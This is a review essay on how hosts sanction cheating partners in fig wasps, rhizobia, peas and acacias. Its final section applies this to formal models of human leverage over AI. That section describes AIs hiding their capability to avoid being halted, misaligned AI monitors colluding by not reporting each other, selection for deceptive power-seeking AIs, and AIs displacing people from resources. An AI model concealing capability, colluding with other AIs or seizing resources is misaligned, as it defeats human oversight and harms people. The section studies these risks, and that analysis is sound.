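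The researchers compared the two wasps when each had a fig to itself and when both species shared one. The cheater produced significantly more offspring in both situations, apparently because it laid more eggs, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Effective "Host Sanctions" Make Fig Wasp Cheating Rare* (2021). Zhang and colleagues found no sign of a sanction strong enough to cancel this advantage, although all 15 earlier studies of actively pollinated figs had found effective sanctions.

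They suggest that the lack of sanctions allowed the wasp to lose its pollinating behaviour and leg combs. This fits the Panamanian figs, where wasps without pollen were most common on the tree with the weakest sanctions. But the wasp might instead have evolved a way to evade sanctions that still work on other wasps. *Punishment enforces cooperation in the fig-wasp mutualism* (2021), a news account of the study, reports that figs with only cheaters formed more gall tissue, which feeds the larvae. If pollinators deprived of pollen also do well in these figs, the tree is lenient towards any wasp that fails to pollinate, but if they do badly, the cheater must have an advantage they lack.

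Cheating does not always bring such an advantage. A related wasp independently evolved into a cheater on another Chinese fig, *Ficus altissima*. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *A switch from mutualist to exploiter is reflected in smaller egg loads*, found that its females carried fewer eggs than the pollinators. The cheaters started about as many galls as the pollinators, but more of their larvae died. The two species still live alongside each other, so a cheating species can persist, at least for a time, even when fewer of its larvae survive.

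Wind may explain why the pollinator of *F. microcarpa* has not disappeared. The pollinator is more common during the monsoon, when the wind blows from the west, and the cheater is more common during the rest of the year. Pollinating fig wasps can travel about 30 kilometres, so the wind may bring new pollinators from other trees. Allen Herre, one of the researchers, described the system as out of equilibrium.

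The cheating wasp can also do without pollinators for longer than a cheating yucca moth can. Its larvae develop in unpollinated figs, and a fig tree can live through many generations of wasps without producing a seed. The two *Eupristina* species are probably each other's closest relatives, an arrangement that Pellmyr and colleagues considered unstable. The Yunnan pair could therefore be a recent split that will not last, or it could persist only through continued immigration.

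Sanctions can also weaken within a single fig species when many wasps enter the same fig. *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* reports an experiment in which *Ficus racemosa* trees dropped about 60% of the unpollinated figs that held one wasp, but none of those that held seven or more. The wasps did not escape entirely, because each had fewer offspring when more wasps shared the fig, especially in unpollinated figs.

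### Destroying the plant's peptides

Some rhizobia interfere with the chemicals a plant uses to control them. *Medicago truncatula* makes hundreds of small proteins called NCR peptides and delivers them to the bacteria inside its nodule cells. High doses can kill the bacteria, while lower doses make them grow larger, copy their DNA repeatedly and stop multiplying, which turns them into bacteroids.

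HrrP is a bacterial enzyme that cuts up NCR peptides. Price, Tanner and colleagues (2015), in *Rhizobial peptidase HrrP cleaves host-encoded signaling peptides and mediates symbiotic compatibility*, traced its gene to a plasmid that some strains carry. The gene alone could increase the number of bacteria in a nodule and, in some combinations of plant and strain, suppress nitrogen fixation. Both effects required a working enzyme. In the laboratory, the purified enzyme broke down a range of NCR peptides.

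*Varietas Delectat*, a review, reports that the affected nodules are much smaller than normal ones. Their bacteroids develop normally at first and switch on the genes for nitrogen fixation, but later fragment and degenerate. The undifferentiated bacteria, which can still reproduce, become more numerous. The nodules therefore supply less nitrogen and may release more bacteria that can infect another plant.

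HrrP's effect on the plant depends on the plant's genes. In *A conserved rhizobial peptidase that interacts with host-derived symbiotic peptides*, Benedict, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) report that a strain with HrrP significantly reduced the growth of one *Medicago* line, A20, but not of another, A17. The undifferentiated bacteria become more numerous even in nodules that fix nitrogen normally. The same gene could therefore make a strain a cheater on one plant and a harmless partner on another.

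Breaking down some of the peptides may be a normal part of the symbiosis. Only about 10% of isolated *Sinorhizobium* strains carry the gene for HrrP, but all 23 fully sequenced genomes of *S. meliloti* contain a related gene, *sapA*. Benedict and colleagues tested 28 of the species' 131 likely peptide-cutting enzymes by making bacteria overproduce each one. Only extra SapA repeatedly reduced plant growth and nodule size. Normal amounts of SapA might protect the bacteria from a lethal dose of peptides while still allowing them to fix nitrogen.

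*Competitiveness and Phylogenetic Relationship of Rhizobial Strains with Different Symbiotic Efficiency* reports one gene resembling the HrrP gene in an inefficient strain of clover rhizobia, but two and three in the strains used for comparison. Finding such a gene is therefore not enough to identify a cheater.

Bacteria may interfere with other plant signals too. In *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, R. Ford Denison and colleagues found that rhizobia that disrupt signalling by ethylene, a plant hormone, accumulated more resources in nodules. They suggest that such manipulation could let a strain succeed whether or not it benefits the plant. The Cape honeybee can also succeed without benefiting its hosts, because it lays eggs that host workers do not treat as worker-laid.

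### Entering with the right signals

Legume roots release compounds called flavonoids, and rhizobia respond by making a signal called Nod factor, which causes root hairs to curl around the bacteria. In *Medicago*, a sugar-based substance on the bacteria then helps them pass down narrow tubes into the root. Bacteria that have picked up the signalling genes on a plasmid can start a nodule even if they cannot fix nitrogen.

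These bacteria get past the plant's checks at the root, and although they still face sanctions inside the nodule, they can benefit from getting in. A sanctioned strain may leave only half as many descendants as a strain that fixes nitrogen, but its relatives without the signalling genes can't enter a nodule at all. The plasmid could therefore spread among those relatives even though its carriers leave fewer descendants per nodule than a nitrogen-fixing strain would. The clover study describes how natural exchange of symbiotic genes can also help the plant, by turning parasitic rhizobia into non-parasitic ones.

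### Why ineffective rhizobia remain common

Mutation continually produces bacteria that cannot fix nitrogen, because losing a single essential gene stops fixation. A nodule that starts from one cell can contain millions of descendants within weeks. Suppose each division has a one in ten million chance of producing such a mutant. After 23 doublings, one cell would have become about 8 million, of which about 20 on average would be non-fixing. These mutants live among normal bacteria and would share in whatever the plant gives the nodule.

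But mutation alone would keep them very rare. If a fraction *u* of bacteria lose the ability to fix each season, and sanctions remove a fraction *s* of the non-fixers' reproduction, non-fixers settle at a frequency of about *u*/*s*. In the example, *u* is 2.3 per million, so if sanctions halve reproduction, non-fixers would make up about 5 in every million bacteria. A mutation rate a thousand times higher would raise this to about 0.5%. Something other than mutation must help ineffective strains where they are common.

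Cheaters may persist despite sanctions because they do better outside the host. Suppose a non-fixing strain survives 30% better than fixing strains for each year in the soil, and sanctions halve its reproduction whenever a host grows there. If a host grows every year, the strain's relative success over each cycle is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. If a host grows only every third year, its relative success is 1.3³ × 0.5, or about 1.1, so the strain spreads despite the sanction.

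Researchers have little evidence on whether ineffective strains have such an advantage. Denison and colleagues point out that many rhizobia may escape slowly from a nodule or die from predation before they can recolonize the soil, but they did not know whether these losses differ between good and poor partners. In the soybean experiment with argon, bacteria that had been fixing nitrogen survived better afterwards in sterile sand, the opposite of what this explanation requires. But all the bacteria came from one strain, so the experiment could not detect inherited differences in survival.

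Mismatch between strains and hosts has more direct support. Benedict and colleagues cite studies in which random pairings of *Medicago* plants and *Sinorhizobium* strains often produced infected nodules that fixed no nitrogen, although each partner could form a working symbiosis with other partners. In one case, the plant causes the failure. In *Microsymbiont discrimination mediated by a host-secreted peptide in Medicago truncatula*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that certain versions of an NCR peptide kill bacteria of a particular strain and make the nodule age early. That strain gains nothing by failing on such a plant, but it can remain common if it does well on other plants nearby.

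Shielding can also help, since a poor strain may avoid some of the penalty in a mixed nodule or when it occupies most of a plant's nodules. Fujita, Aoki and Kawaguchi (2014), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Nitrogen Fixation in the Legume–Rhizobia Symbiosis*, modelled the more general case in which sanctions remove only part of the gain from cheating. With linear costs and benefits, the success of strain *i* in their model is proportional to

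(1 + *bx̄*)(1 − *cx*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is how much the strain fixes, from 0 to 1, *x̄* is the average across the plant's *n* nodules, *b* is the strength of the benefit and *c* is the cost of fixing. Stronger sanctions lower *c*. Starting from bacteria that fix nothing, fixation evolves only if *c* is less than *b*/*n*. With *b* at 3, that limit is 0.6 for a plant with five nodules but only 0.03 for a plant with 100.

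With five nodules, fixation rises to its maximum when *c* is 0.1, settles at about half the maximum when *c* is 0.22, and never evolves when *c* is 0.7. If costs rise nonlinearly, the population can also split into full cooperators and complete cheaters that coexist. Mixed nodules do not always help cheaters, which disappear from them in some conditions.

The model assumes that a strain that fixes less nitrogen always grows better than others on the same plant, so it can explain why cheaters persist under weak or incomplete sanctions. It does not apply to cases like the soybean experiment, where non-fixing bacteria left half as many descendants as fixing ones.

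Researchers could compare these explanations by collecting ineffective strains from the field and testing them on several hosts.

| Explanation | What the ineffective strains should be like |
|---|---|
| Mutation | Rare, with damaged fixation genes, and ineffective on every host |
| Success outside the host | Better than other strains at surviving or growing in soil |
| Mismatch | Effective on some other host that grows nearby |
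| Shielding | More successful when they share nodules or are already common |

Several of these explanations could apply to the same strain. On current evidence, mutation produces new non-fixers but cannot keep them common by itself, and mismatch is the best-supported explanation for many of the failures seen in *Medicago*.

### Bacteria that evolve faster than plants

*Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* describes two risks that legumes face because rhizobia reproduce much faster than their hosts. A plant with selfish bacteria may do worse than neighbours with better ones, and the whole local plant population may suffer over time as the bacteria in its soil fix less nitrogen.

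Division times alone exaggerate the bacteria's advantage. A bacterium that divided every four hours would go through 180 generations in 30 days, but one cell can produce 8 million in only 23 doublings. Population size matters at least as much, because millions of cells give a rare mutation many chances to occur. Plasmids also help by letting bacteria acquire a working gene, such as the one for HrrP, in a single step.

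Rapid evolution can also help the host, because a better strain can take over within a few plant generations, as it did on some *Medicago* lines in Rebecca Batstone's experiment.

How much fast evolution helps a cheater depends on what the host responds to. A plant that reduces the supply to any nodule providing little nitrogen does not need a new defence for each mutation that stops fixation. A response that depends on particular peptides is easier to defeat, because one enzyme can destroy many of them. However, *Negotiating mutualism* notes that some host genotypes appear totally resistant to one such enzyme, HrrP, and get normal amounts of nitrogen from strains that carry it. Where resistant plants already exist, selection can make them more common without a new mutation.

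Yucca moths show that a cheater doesn't need short generations to escape sanctions. They take at least a year to complete a generation, yet some have evolved ways around their host's response. Pellmyr and colleagues concluded that the cheating species have existed for a long time, so yuccas have had time to evolve a defence against them. If dropping infested fruit would lose a yucca more seeds than it saved, selection would be unlikely to favour it, even in a plant that evolved much faster.

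## When do hosts lose their hold on a partner or stop using it?

A host can lose leverage even if its partner evolves no new way to cheat. Clover grew less well with bacteria from soil that researchers had fertilized for decades. Newer soybean varieties did worse than older ones when both good and bad rhizobia were present. Peas under attack by aphids stopped favouring the better strain inside mixed nodules. A sanction also matters less to a partner that can live without the host. Some acacias strengthen their hold on the ants that live on them by producing nectar that makes the ants dependent on it.

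### Clover after decades of fertilizer

Legumes need rhizobia less when the soil already supplies nitrogen. At the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, researchers compared two plots in each of six fields, one fertilized with nitrogen for more than 20 years and the other never fertilized. Dylan Weese, Katy Heath and colleagues published the results in 2015, and the University of Illinois News Bureau describes them in *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms*.

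The team collected rhizobia from nodules in fertilized and unfertilized plots and grew legumes with them in a greenhouse. Plants with bacteria from the fertilized plots produced 17–30% less biomass and significantly less chlorophyll. The same families of rhizobia lived in both kinds of plot, so the bacteria had apparently evolved to help less.

Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, tested soil from the same long-term experiment after 33 years of fertilization. They mixed soil samples with water, added the mixture to pots of clover and gave the plants no other nitrogen. Clover that received soil from the fertilized plots produced 55% less aboveground biomass.

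This loss was larger partly because whole soils differ in which bacteria are common as well as in the quality of individual strains. The bacterium that dominates clover nodules at the site was about a third as common in the fertilized soil, and plants were less likely to form nodules when it was scarce. The nodules that did form were also more likely to contain poor partners. A version of the symbiosis plasmid that makes rhizobia less helpful was more than 28 times as common in nodules from the fertilized soil.

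Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to scarcer partners and half to worse ones. Their model estimated effects of 0.44 and 0.25 standard deviations, which did not differ significantly but are too uncertain to establish an even split. Scarcity still seems to matter as well as quality, so a host that stops using a partner may find few good ones left when it needs them again.

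Neither experiment shows that the plants had stopped sanctioning poor strains. Weaker selection by legumes is one possible cause, according to *Short-term fertilizer application alters phenotypic traits of symbiotic nitrogen fixing bacteria*, but fertilizer could also directly favour bacteria that grow well in nutrient-rich soil. GEMS's *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* notes that fertilizer also reduces the number of legumes and the light that reaches low plants, and that either change could affect how rhizobia evolve. The project has grown plants in soil from the long-term plots to separate these causes.

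Jennifer Lau, who led the 2015 study with Heath, does not know whether the rhizobia would become cooperative again if fertilization stopped, according to the Long Term Ecological Research (LTER) Network. Adding cooperative rhizobia to the soil might help, but they could disappear again if the bacteria that replaced them compete better there.

### Why harsher sanctions might not help

The Michigan results seem to conflict with a soybean experiment. In *Measured sanctions*, Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006) varied how much nitrogen the bacteria fixed and also added nitrate, a form of nitrogen that plants can take up from the soil. Soybeans given nitrate imposed more severe sanctions. If fertilizer strengthens sanctions, we might expect it to favour better rhizobia.

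*How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* reports that nitrate reduced nodule size and bacterial fitness by about the same proportion in good and poor nodules, which makes the conflict smaller. Suppose a good nodule would normally release 100 bacteria and a poor one 50, and nitrate reduces both by 40%. They then release 60 and 30, so the poor strain still leaves half as many descendants as the good one. The plant has cut back on the whole symbiosis without selecting more strongly between strains.

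Smaller nodules also release fewer bacteria, so a larger share of the next generation comes from bacteria that stayed in the soil. If poor strains survive better there, they could spread even though the plant discriminates against them as effectively as before. A short experiment on soybeans would miss this because it would not follow the bacteria through years in the soil.

The experimenters limited fixation in the soybean experiment by changing the gas, so the poor fixers may also not have saved the energy that a natural cheater would. Legumes may not all respond alike, since nitrogen fertilizer reportedly removed sanctions in *Lotus japonicus*.

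Earlier models by West, Kiers and colleagues predicted that soil nitrogen would have little effect on the evolution of nitrogen fixation. The models assumed that plants with plenty of nitrogen would still consistently penalize even moderately poor strains, but few studies have reported this. A field study by Schmidt, Weese and Lau found that crop management had little effect on the mutualism, but management also changed the soil's structure and organic content, which could have hidden an effect of fertilizer.

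### Breeding soybeans in rich soil

Plant breeders could weaken sanctions without meaning to. In fertilized soil, a plant that wastes carbon on poor nodules may still yield well, so breeders who select for yield have little reason to reject it. *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes* describes a second possible cause. A gene that improves another trait, such as defence against disease, may also make the plant worse at managing its bacteria.

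Kiers, Hutton and Denison (2007), in *Human selection and the relaxation of legume defences against ineffective rhizobia*, grew six soybean cultivars, representing 60 years of breeding, with both effective and ineffective strains of rhizobia. *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions*, a review, reports that the newer cultivars produced less seed than the older ones. They also fell further short of their own full potential when they had mixed strains, so their lower yields were not just due to being smaller or less productive plants in general.

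This is evidence that older cultivars cope better with poor rhizobia, but seed production doesn't show how they do it. They might starve ineffective nodules more severely or form fewer of them. Six soybean cultivars are also a small sample, and other crops may have changed differently.

Millar, Piovia-Scott and Porter, in *Impacts of domestication on the rhizobial mutualism of five legumes*, compared soybean, chickpea, lentil, pea and peanut with their wild relatives at six to eight nitrogen levels. Wild soybean benefited more from rhizobia than cultivated soybean did when nitrogen was scarce. Cultivated chickpeas stopped forming nodules at a lower nitrogen level than wild ones did. In lentil, pea and peanut, cultivated and wild plants did not differ in how much they benefited from rhizobia or in how nitrogen affected their number of nodules.

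Breeding therefore does not always disrupt the symbiosis. But Millar and colleagues gave each crop and its wild relatives only one strain, so they tested how readily the plants used rhizobia, not whether they could tell a good strain from a bad one. A chickpea that gives up nodules early may still discriminate well among those it keeps.

Some crops have also lost potential partners. The review reports that, in one soil, peas and broad beans partnered with a narrower range of rhizobia than several wild legumes did, and that modern chickpeas partnered with fewer kinds than their wild ancestor. A plant that can use fewer strains is less likely to find a better one, so it may have to tolerate a mediocre partner even if its sanctions still work.

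### The paradox of choice

Effective sanctions can make poor partners so rare that hosts gain little from discriminating against them. If hosts then evolve to be less choosy, cheaters can return.

Foster and Kokko (2006), in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, modelled hosts and symbionts that evolve together. A symbiont's level of cooperation is *b*, from 0 to 1, and the host's choosiness is *c*. The host divides its help so that each symbiont's share is proportional to

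*e*^(*bc*).

When *c* is 0, every symbiont gets the same share. When *c* is 2, a full cooperator gets about 7.4 times as much as a symbiont that gives nothing.

If we set *c* to 2 in this formula and assume that symbionts cooperate either fully or not at all, we can calculate what a host gains by choosing between them.

| Cooperators among the symbionts | Share of the host's help that goes to cooperators | Gain from choosing (percentage points) |
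|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 7% | 6 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

A host gains most from choosing among partners when they vary in quality. If choosing takes a fixed amount of effort, it can be worthwhile when half the partners are good but wasteful when 99% are good or almost all are bad. Hosts therefore do not necessarily become choosy again once cheaters have taken over.

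The simulations ran for 2,000 generations. In each generation, some symbionts arrived from an outside population that included less cooperative ones. At one set of costs, cooperation collapsed when these newcomers made up one in 100,000 symbionts. Choosiness disappeared first, then the symbionts' cooperation and finally the hosts'. With one newcomer in 10,000, choosiness and cooperation rose and fell in cycles. With one in 100, both lasted. A steady supply of mutants that cooperated slightly less had the same stabilizing effect.

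Cooperation collapsed even though choosing partners reduced the hosts' fitness only slightly. In the run where this happened, the reduction in average fitness never exceeded 5%, and it was below 2% when the symbionts stopped cooperating. Foster and Kokko point out that nobody had measured this reduction in nature. It may be close to zero if plants rely on the same general response that moves carbon away from damaged roots.

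Poor partners are also usually fairly common in the wild. Many rhizobia fix little or no nitrogen, so legumes still have a reason to discriminate among them. A parasite that is separate from the partner can also give hosts a reason to maintain control. Fungus-growing ants tend their gardens and remove foreign strains, and a specialist parasite can destroy a badly tended garden. Ants that stopped tending would lose their food even if every strain of their own fungus were a good partner.

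### Peas under attack

Enforcement can also compete with other demands on a host. *Managing Friends and Foes* examined whether peas still sanction poor rhizobia when aphids attack them. The researchers gave peas a normal strain and a mutant that fixed no nitrogen because it could not take up dicarboxylates, the acids that fuel fixation. Red and green fluorescent markers showed which strain occupied each part of a nodule. About four weeks after inoculation, they put aphids on some of the plants for 72 hours, then harvested all the plants about two weeks later.

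| Comparison on plants with both strains | Without aphids | With aphids |
|---|---|---|
| Separate nodules | Fixing nodules larger | Fixing nodules larger |
| Mixed nodules | Fixing strain occupied 39% more area | No significant difference |

Averaged over all treatments, nodules with only the fixing strain were about twice as large as those with only the mutant. Aphid attack therefore left the plants' response to whole nodules intact but removed the difference between strains inside mixed ones. About 15% of nodules showed both colours, although some of these may have been neighbouring nodules that touched in the images. If that figure is roughly right, aphids would protect poor strains in a minority of nodules.

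Some of the aphids carried a plant virus. Among 20 infected plants with both strains, those that favoured the fixing strain more strongly inside mixed nodules had more of the virus. This fits a trade-off in which a plant that puts more into sanctions has less for defence. But the researchers didn't manipulate either the sanctions or the amount of virus, so the virus might have affected the sanctions instead.

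The result for mixed nodules also conflicts with Underwood and colleagues, who found no sign that peas penalize individual cells. The two studies used different mutants and measures. A mutant that cannot take up its main fuel might occupy less space because it grows poorly, even if the plant treats both strains alike. Poor growth alone would not explain why the difference disappeared when aphids attacked. Still, counts of each strain's living bacteria, with and without aphids, would be better evidence that sanctions had stopped.

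The experiment included one wild and one cultivated pea. Both favoured the fixing strain in separate nodules, and the study detected no difference between them in mixed nodules. Like the comparison of five crops, it found no sign that breeding has weakened this part of the symbiosis in peas.

### When there is no better partner

The same experiment shows how much a host's response depends on having an alternative partner. On plants with only one strain, fixing nodules were 21% larger than non-fixing ones. When both strains shared a plant, fixing nodules were 35% larger than on single-strain plants and non-fixing nodules were 20% smaller, which made the fixing nodules roughly twice the size of the non-fixing ones.

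Part of the 21% difference may come from partner fidelity feedback, because plants with only the fixing strain grew better. The 20% reduction is better evidence of a sanction, because the two cases differed only in the non-fixing strain's competitor.

A host with no better partner can still withhold carbon, but it may lose more than it gains by doing so. This is why peas keep feeding a mediocre strain when the alternative is worse. A host that would lose by using its leverage has little protection against a poor partner.

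### Partners that can live alone

A sanction also has less effect when the partner gets most of what it needs elsewhere. Suppose a plant halves a strain's reproduction in nodules, where a fraction *h* of the strain's total reproduction normally takes place. The strain then loses 0.5*h* of its total, which is almost half if *h* is 99% but only 5% if *h* is 10%. A sanction has to remove about 23% of total reproduction to cancel a 30% gain from cheating, so this one would work only if *h* were above about 46%.

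If *h* keeps falling, the partner may abandon the mutualism and live alone. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) lists abandonment as one of three ways mutualisms break down. The other two are switching to new partners and becoming harmful to the existing one. Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms argued in 2006 that mutualisms may end more often in a return to independent life than in parasitism, although theorists had paid more attention to parasitism.

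Some flowering plants have stopped using animal pollinators. They evolved to produce large amounts of small pollen grains that wind could carry between flowers. A pollinator cannot make such a plant cooperate by withholding its visits.

Seed plants have completely lost their partnership with mycorrhizal fungi about 25 separate times, and the loss seems to last only where the plant has another kind of root partner or has evolved another way to get nutrients. A partner that leaves therefore needs another source of the service, much as a client fish benefits from leaving a cleaning station only if it can visit another.

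Rhizobia may be able to leave legumes quite easily, since many carry their symbiosis genes on a plasmid they can lose. Of the 172 types of rhizobia and related bacteria that Bedwell and colleagues identified, 73% never appeared in the clover nodules they examined. This shows that many relatives of clover's partners can persist in soil, but not that they abandoned legumes. Some may use other hosts, and the ancestors of others may never have lived in nodules.

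*The evolution of mutualistic dependence* (2020), a review, predicted that less dependent partners would return to independent life more often than highly dependent ones, and found supporting evidence. Partners that have lost the ability to live alone, such as specialized mycorrhizal fungi, have less choice.

### Acacias that keep ants dependent

Some hosts make their partners more dependent. Certain acacias house and feed *Pseudomyrmex* ants, which defend them against plant-eating animals. The trees' nectar contains no sucrose, the ordinary sugar in many other plants' nectar. Ants need an enzyme called invertase to break sucrose into smaller sugars they can use. Adult workers of these species have little active invertase, so they depend on the acacia for sugars that are already broken down.

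Martin Heil and colleagues reported in 2014 that the tree itself causes this, because its nectar contains another enzyme, chitinase, which blocks invertase in the ant's gut. A worker's first food as an adult is the acacia's nectar, and after eating it she can no longer digest sucrose properly. She has to keep feeding on the tree's nectar, even if other sources of sugar are nearby.

The acacia makes the alternatives an ant could switch to less valuable, without improving what it offers. The nectar also ties the ants' food supply to the tree's health. A colony that occupies the whole tree will have less food if it lets other animals strip the leaves. If several colonies share a tree, each could still leave the defence to the others.

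The tree's nectar blocks a worker ant's invertase, the enzyme that digests sucrose, but does not remove the gene for it, so the nectar has to act on each new worker. An ant whose invertase resisted the nectar could feed elsewhere, and selection might favour that resistance if ants did better by leaving the tree. The nectar also would not hold an ant that never depended on the tree for sugar.

### Conditions that change a host's leverage

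| Condition | Effect on leverage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The host gets the service elsewhere | The host supplies its partners less, so it has less to withhold | Soybeans with added nitrate form smaller nodules of every kind |
| The host discriminates less well | Poor partners may lose less by giving little | Newer soybean cultivars do worse with mixed strains |
| Nearly all partners are good | Choosiness brings little benefit and may disappear | Foster and Kokko's simulations with few newcomers |
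| Another demand competes with enforcement | The host may respond less precisely | Peas attacked by aphids no longer favour the fixing strain in mixed nodules |
| The host has no better partner | Withholding harms the host too | Peas keep feeding a mediocre strain when the only other strain fixes nothing |
| The partner can live without the host | A sanction takes away less of what the partner needs | Wind-pollinated plants no longer depend on animals |
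| The host blocks the partner's alternatives | Withholding harms the partner more | Acacia nectar leaves ants unable to use sucrose |

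## What do formal models say about human sanctions on AI?

Three recent models address how long people could keep AI systems cooperative by withholding what the systems need or by penalizing them. In all three, human leverage weakens as AI becomes less dependent on people. The models differ on what happens next, whether competition between AI systems helps people, and whether harsher penalties are better. Their numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved.

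### How much a dependent AI would give up

Mohseni treats people and AI as two parties that divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x*, and the AI gets the rest. Alignment is the weight the AI gives to human welfare. The model first sets it to zero, so the AI leaves people resources only if this increases its own output. Four other quantities matter:

- *θ* is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human support. It is 0 for an AI that can produce nothing alone and 1 for an AI that does not need people.
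- *x̄* is the share people must have to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI uses.
- *x*ₕ is the share that leaves people as well off as they were before AI.
- *γ* is the cost people can impose on the AI if the two sides fail to agree, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.

People may need a smaller share of resources than they had before, because AI makes resources more productive. Human welfare in the model is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *x* is people's share of resources and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, *s* is 1 and people have everything, so their welfare is about 0.63. With AI, they reach the same welfare with a share of 1/*s*, so if *s* is 5, *x*ₕ is 0.2. Suppose also that *x̄* is 0.1.

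If the AI takes everything, it produces a fraction *θ* of its maximum. If it leaves people a share *x* that keeps them working, it produces 1 − *x*. It therefore gains from human support only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*, while people gain only if *x* is more than *x*ₕ. A share that benefits both sides exists only if

*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

In the example, that limit is 0.8.

| Independence (*θ*) | Most the AI would give up | Shares that benefit both sides |
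|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Between 0.2 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Between 0.2 and 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Between 0.2 and 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | None |
| 1 | 0 | None |

The AI's capability does not appear in the condition. If an AI becomes ten times as productive both with and without human help, it needs people as much as before.

People can get more if they can also impose costs. The AI will then give up a share of up to 1 − *θ* + *γ*, where *γ* is the fraction of its potential output that people can destroy. When *θ* is 1, people in the example stay as well off as before only if *γ* is more than 0.2. The same threat becomes weaker as the AI grows. If people could destroy 30 units of output, *γ* would be 0.3 against an AI that could produce 100 units, but 0.03 against one that could produce 1,000. Mohseni does not count an arrangement that rests on threats alone as a mutualism, because the AI would do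 better if people did not exist.

### What people actually get

Even if some share would benefit both people and the AI, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each party only its outside option, which is what it would have if negotiations failed. For people, this may be worse than life before AI, because they could lose land, energy or materials to the AI.

Mohseni shows that an AI with almost all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working, or their outside option if that is better. In the example, a share of 0.1 gives people a welfare of 0.39. If a breakdown would halve their pre-AI welfare, their outside option is 0.32, so they accept 0.39 and end up about 38% worse off than before AI, even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

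In a sweep of 16,384 parameter combinations, some share would have benefited both sides in 62.3% of cases. Without alignment, the bargain they reached benefited both sides in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

Competition can change the terms of exchange, much as it does between fungi on a plant. If several AIs compete for human help, the human share rises, but never above 1 − *θ*. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, the AI can choose the group that asks for the least, and each group gets only its outside option. People therefore have leverage when they control something the AI cannot get elsewhere. A small group that controlled the supply of computer chips might prosper while most people became worse off.

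Once people have no leverage, only alignment can keep them as well off as before. With the numbers above, an AI that could produce 10 units would have to give human welfare a weight of at least 0.76 out of 1, and one that could produce 1,000 units would have to give it at least 0.997. The exact values depend on the units, and the rise towards 1 depends on assuming that the AI always has valuable uses for more resources. When Mohseni removed that assumption from the parameter sweep, no case needed a weight of 0.9 or more.

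People might also try to stop AI development while they still can. In the model, an AI that will become stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so people may halt its development even when continuing could have benefited both sides. In one example, people made halts that left both sides worse off in 65% of the later situations when the AI had no alignment, and in 86% when its alignment was 0.8. Partial alignment made halting more common because it gave people a better deal in the first period, so they had more to lose by continuing.

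### Sanctions on less aligned variants

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had already argued informally that competition between companies and between militaries would favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power. He argued that if some developers built altruistic systems, others would build less altruistic ones that outcompeted them, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic to others. Among rhizobia, a plant's sanctions can reverse that advantage by letting helpful strains outcompete selfish ones.

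Mohseni's model of selection includes such a response. AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share *x*ₐ, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction *σ* of its resources. The aligned variant therefore keeps 1 − *x*ₐ, while the misaligned one keeps 1 − *σq* on average. Misaligned variants spread if

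*σq* < *x*ₐ.

This is the same condition as for cheating rhizobia in the first section. If *x*ₐ is 0.2, monitors that detect 90% of misaligned variants and halve the resources of those they detect impose an average penalty of 0.45, which is more than enough. If they detect only 30%, the average penalty falls to 0.15, and misaligned variants spread.

The result changes if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors do not report other misaligned variants, so detection becomes less likely as misalignment spreads. If monitors would detect 90% of misaligned variants in a fully aligned population, those variants die out when they start below about 56% of the population and take over when they start above it. In some insect colonies, by contrast, workers that cheat still police others.

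Detection could also fail because of how people use evaluations. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Mohseni finds that, if such AIs are not too common and concealment is easy enough, every highly capable AI does better by appearing less capable, whether or not it is aligned. Evaluations then fail to identify the systems people wanted to stop, and concealment is not evidence of misalignment.

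The selection result assumes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, but developers and customers also decide which systems to copy. Mohseni allows for this by counting any loss as a sanction, including when a developer retires a variant or customers leave it. This makes the result nearly true by definition, because a variant that keeps more will spread unless something takes enough away from it. The model does not establish how large *x*ₐ, *σ* and *q* are, which is what matters in practice.

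### Objections and replies

Mohseni argues that when very unequal partners stay together for a long time in nature, as hosts and their mitochondria have, the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a biochemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. If people lasted because AI controlled their reproduction, they would be in the position of a domesticated species.

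Another objection is that economic growth could make people very cheap to support. Mohseni agrees, but replies that an AI that neither needs nor cares about people has no reason to spend even a little on them. Growth does weaken the case for near-perfect alignment, because the alignment required stays below a fixed limit if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability.

An AI that does not need people might also leave them alone, and Mohseni accepts that they would then keep what they had before. This holds only if the AI does not want their resources, since it could harm them without violence by outbidding them for land and energy.

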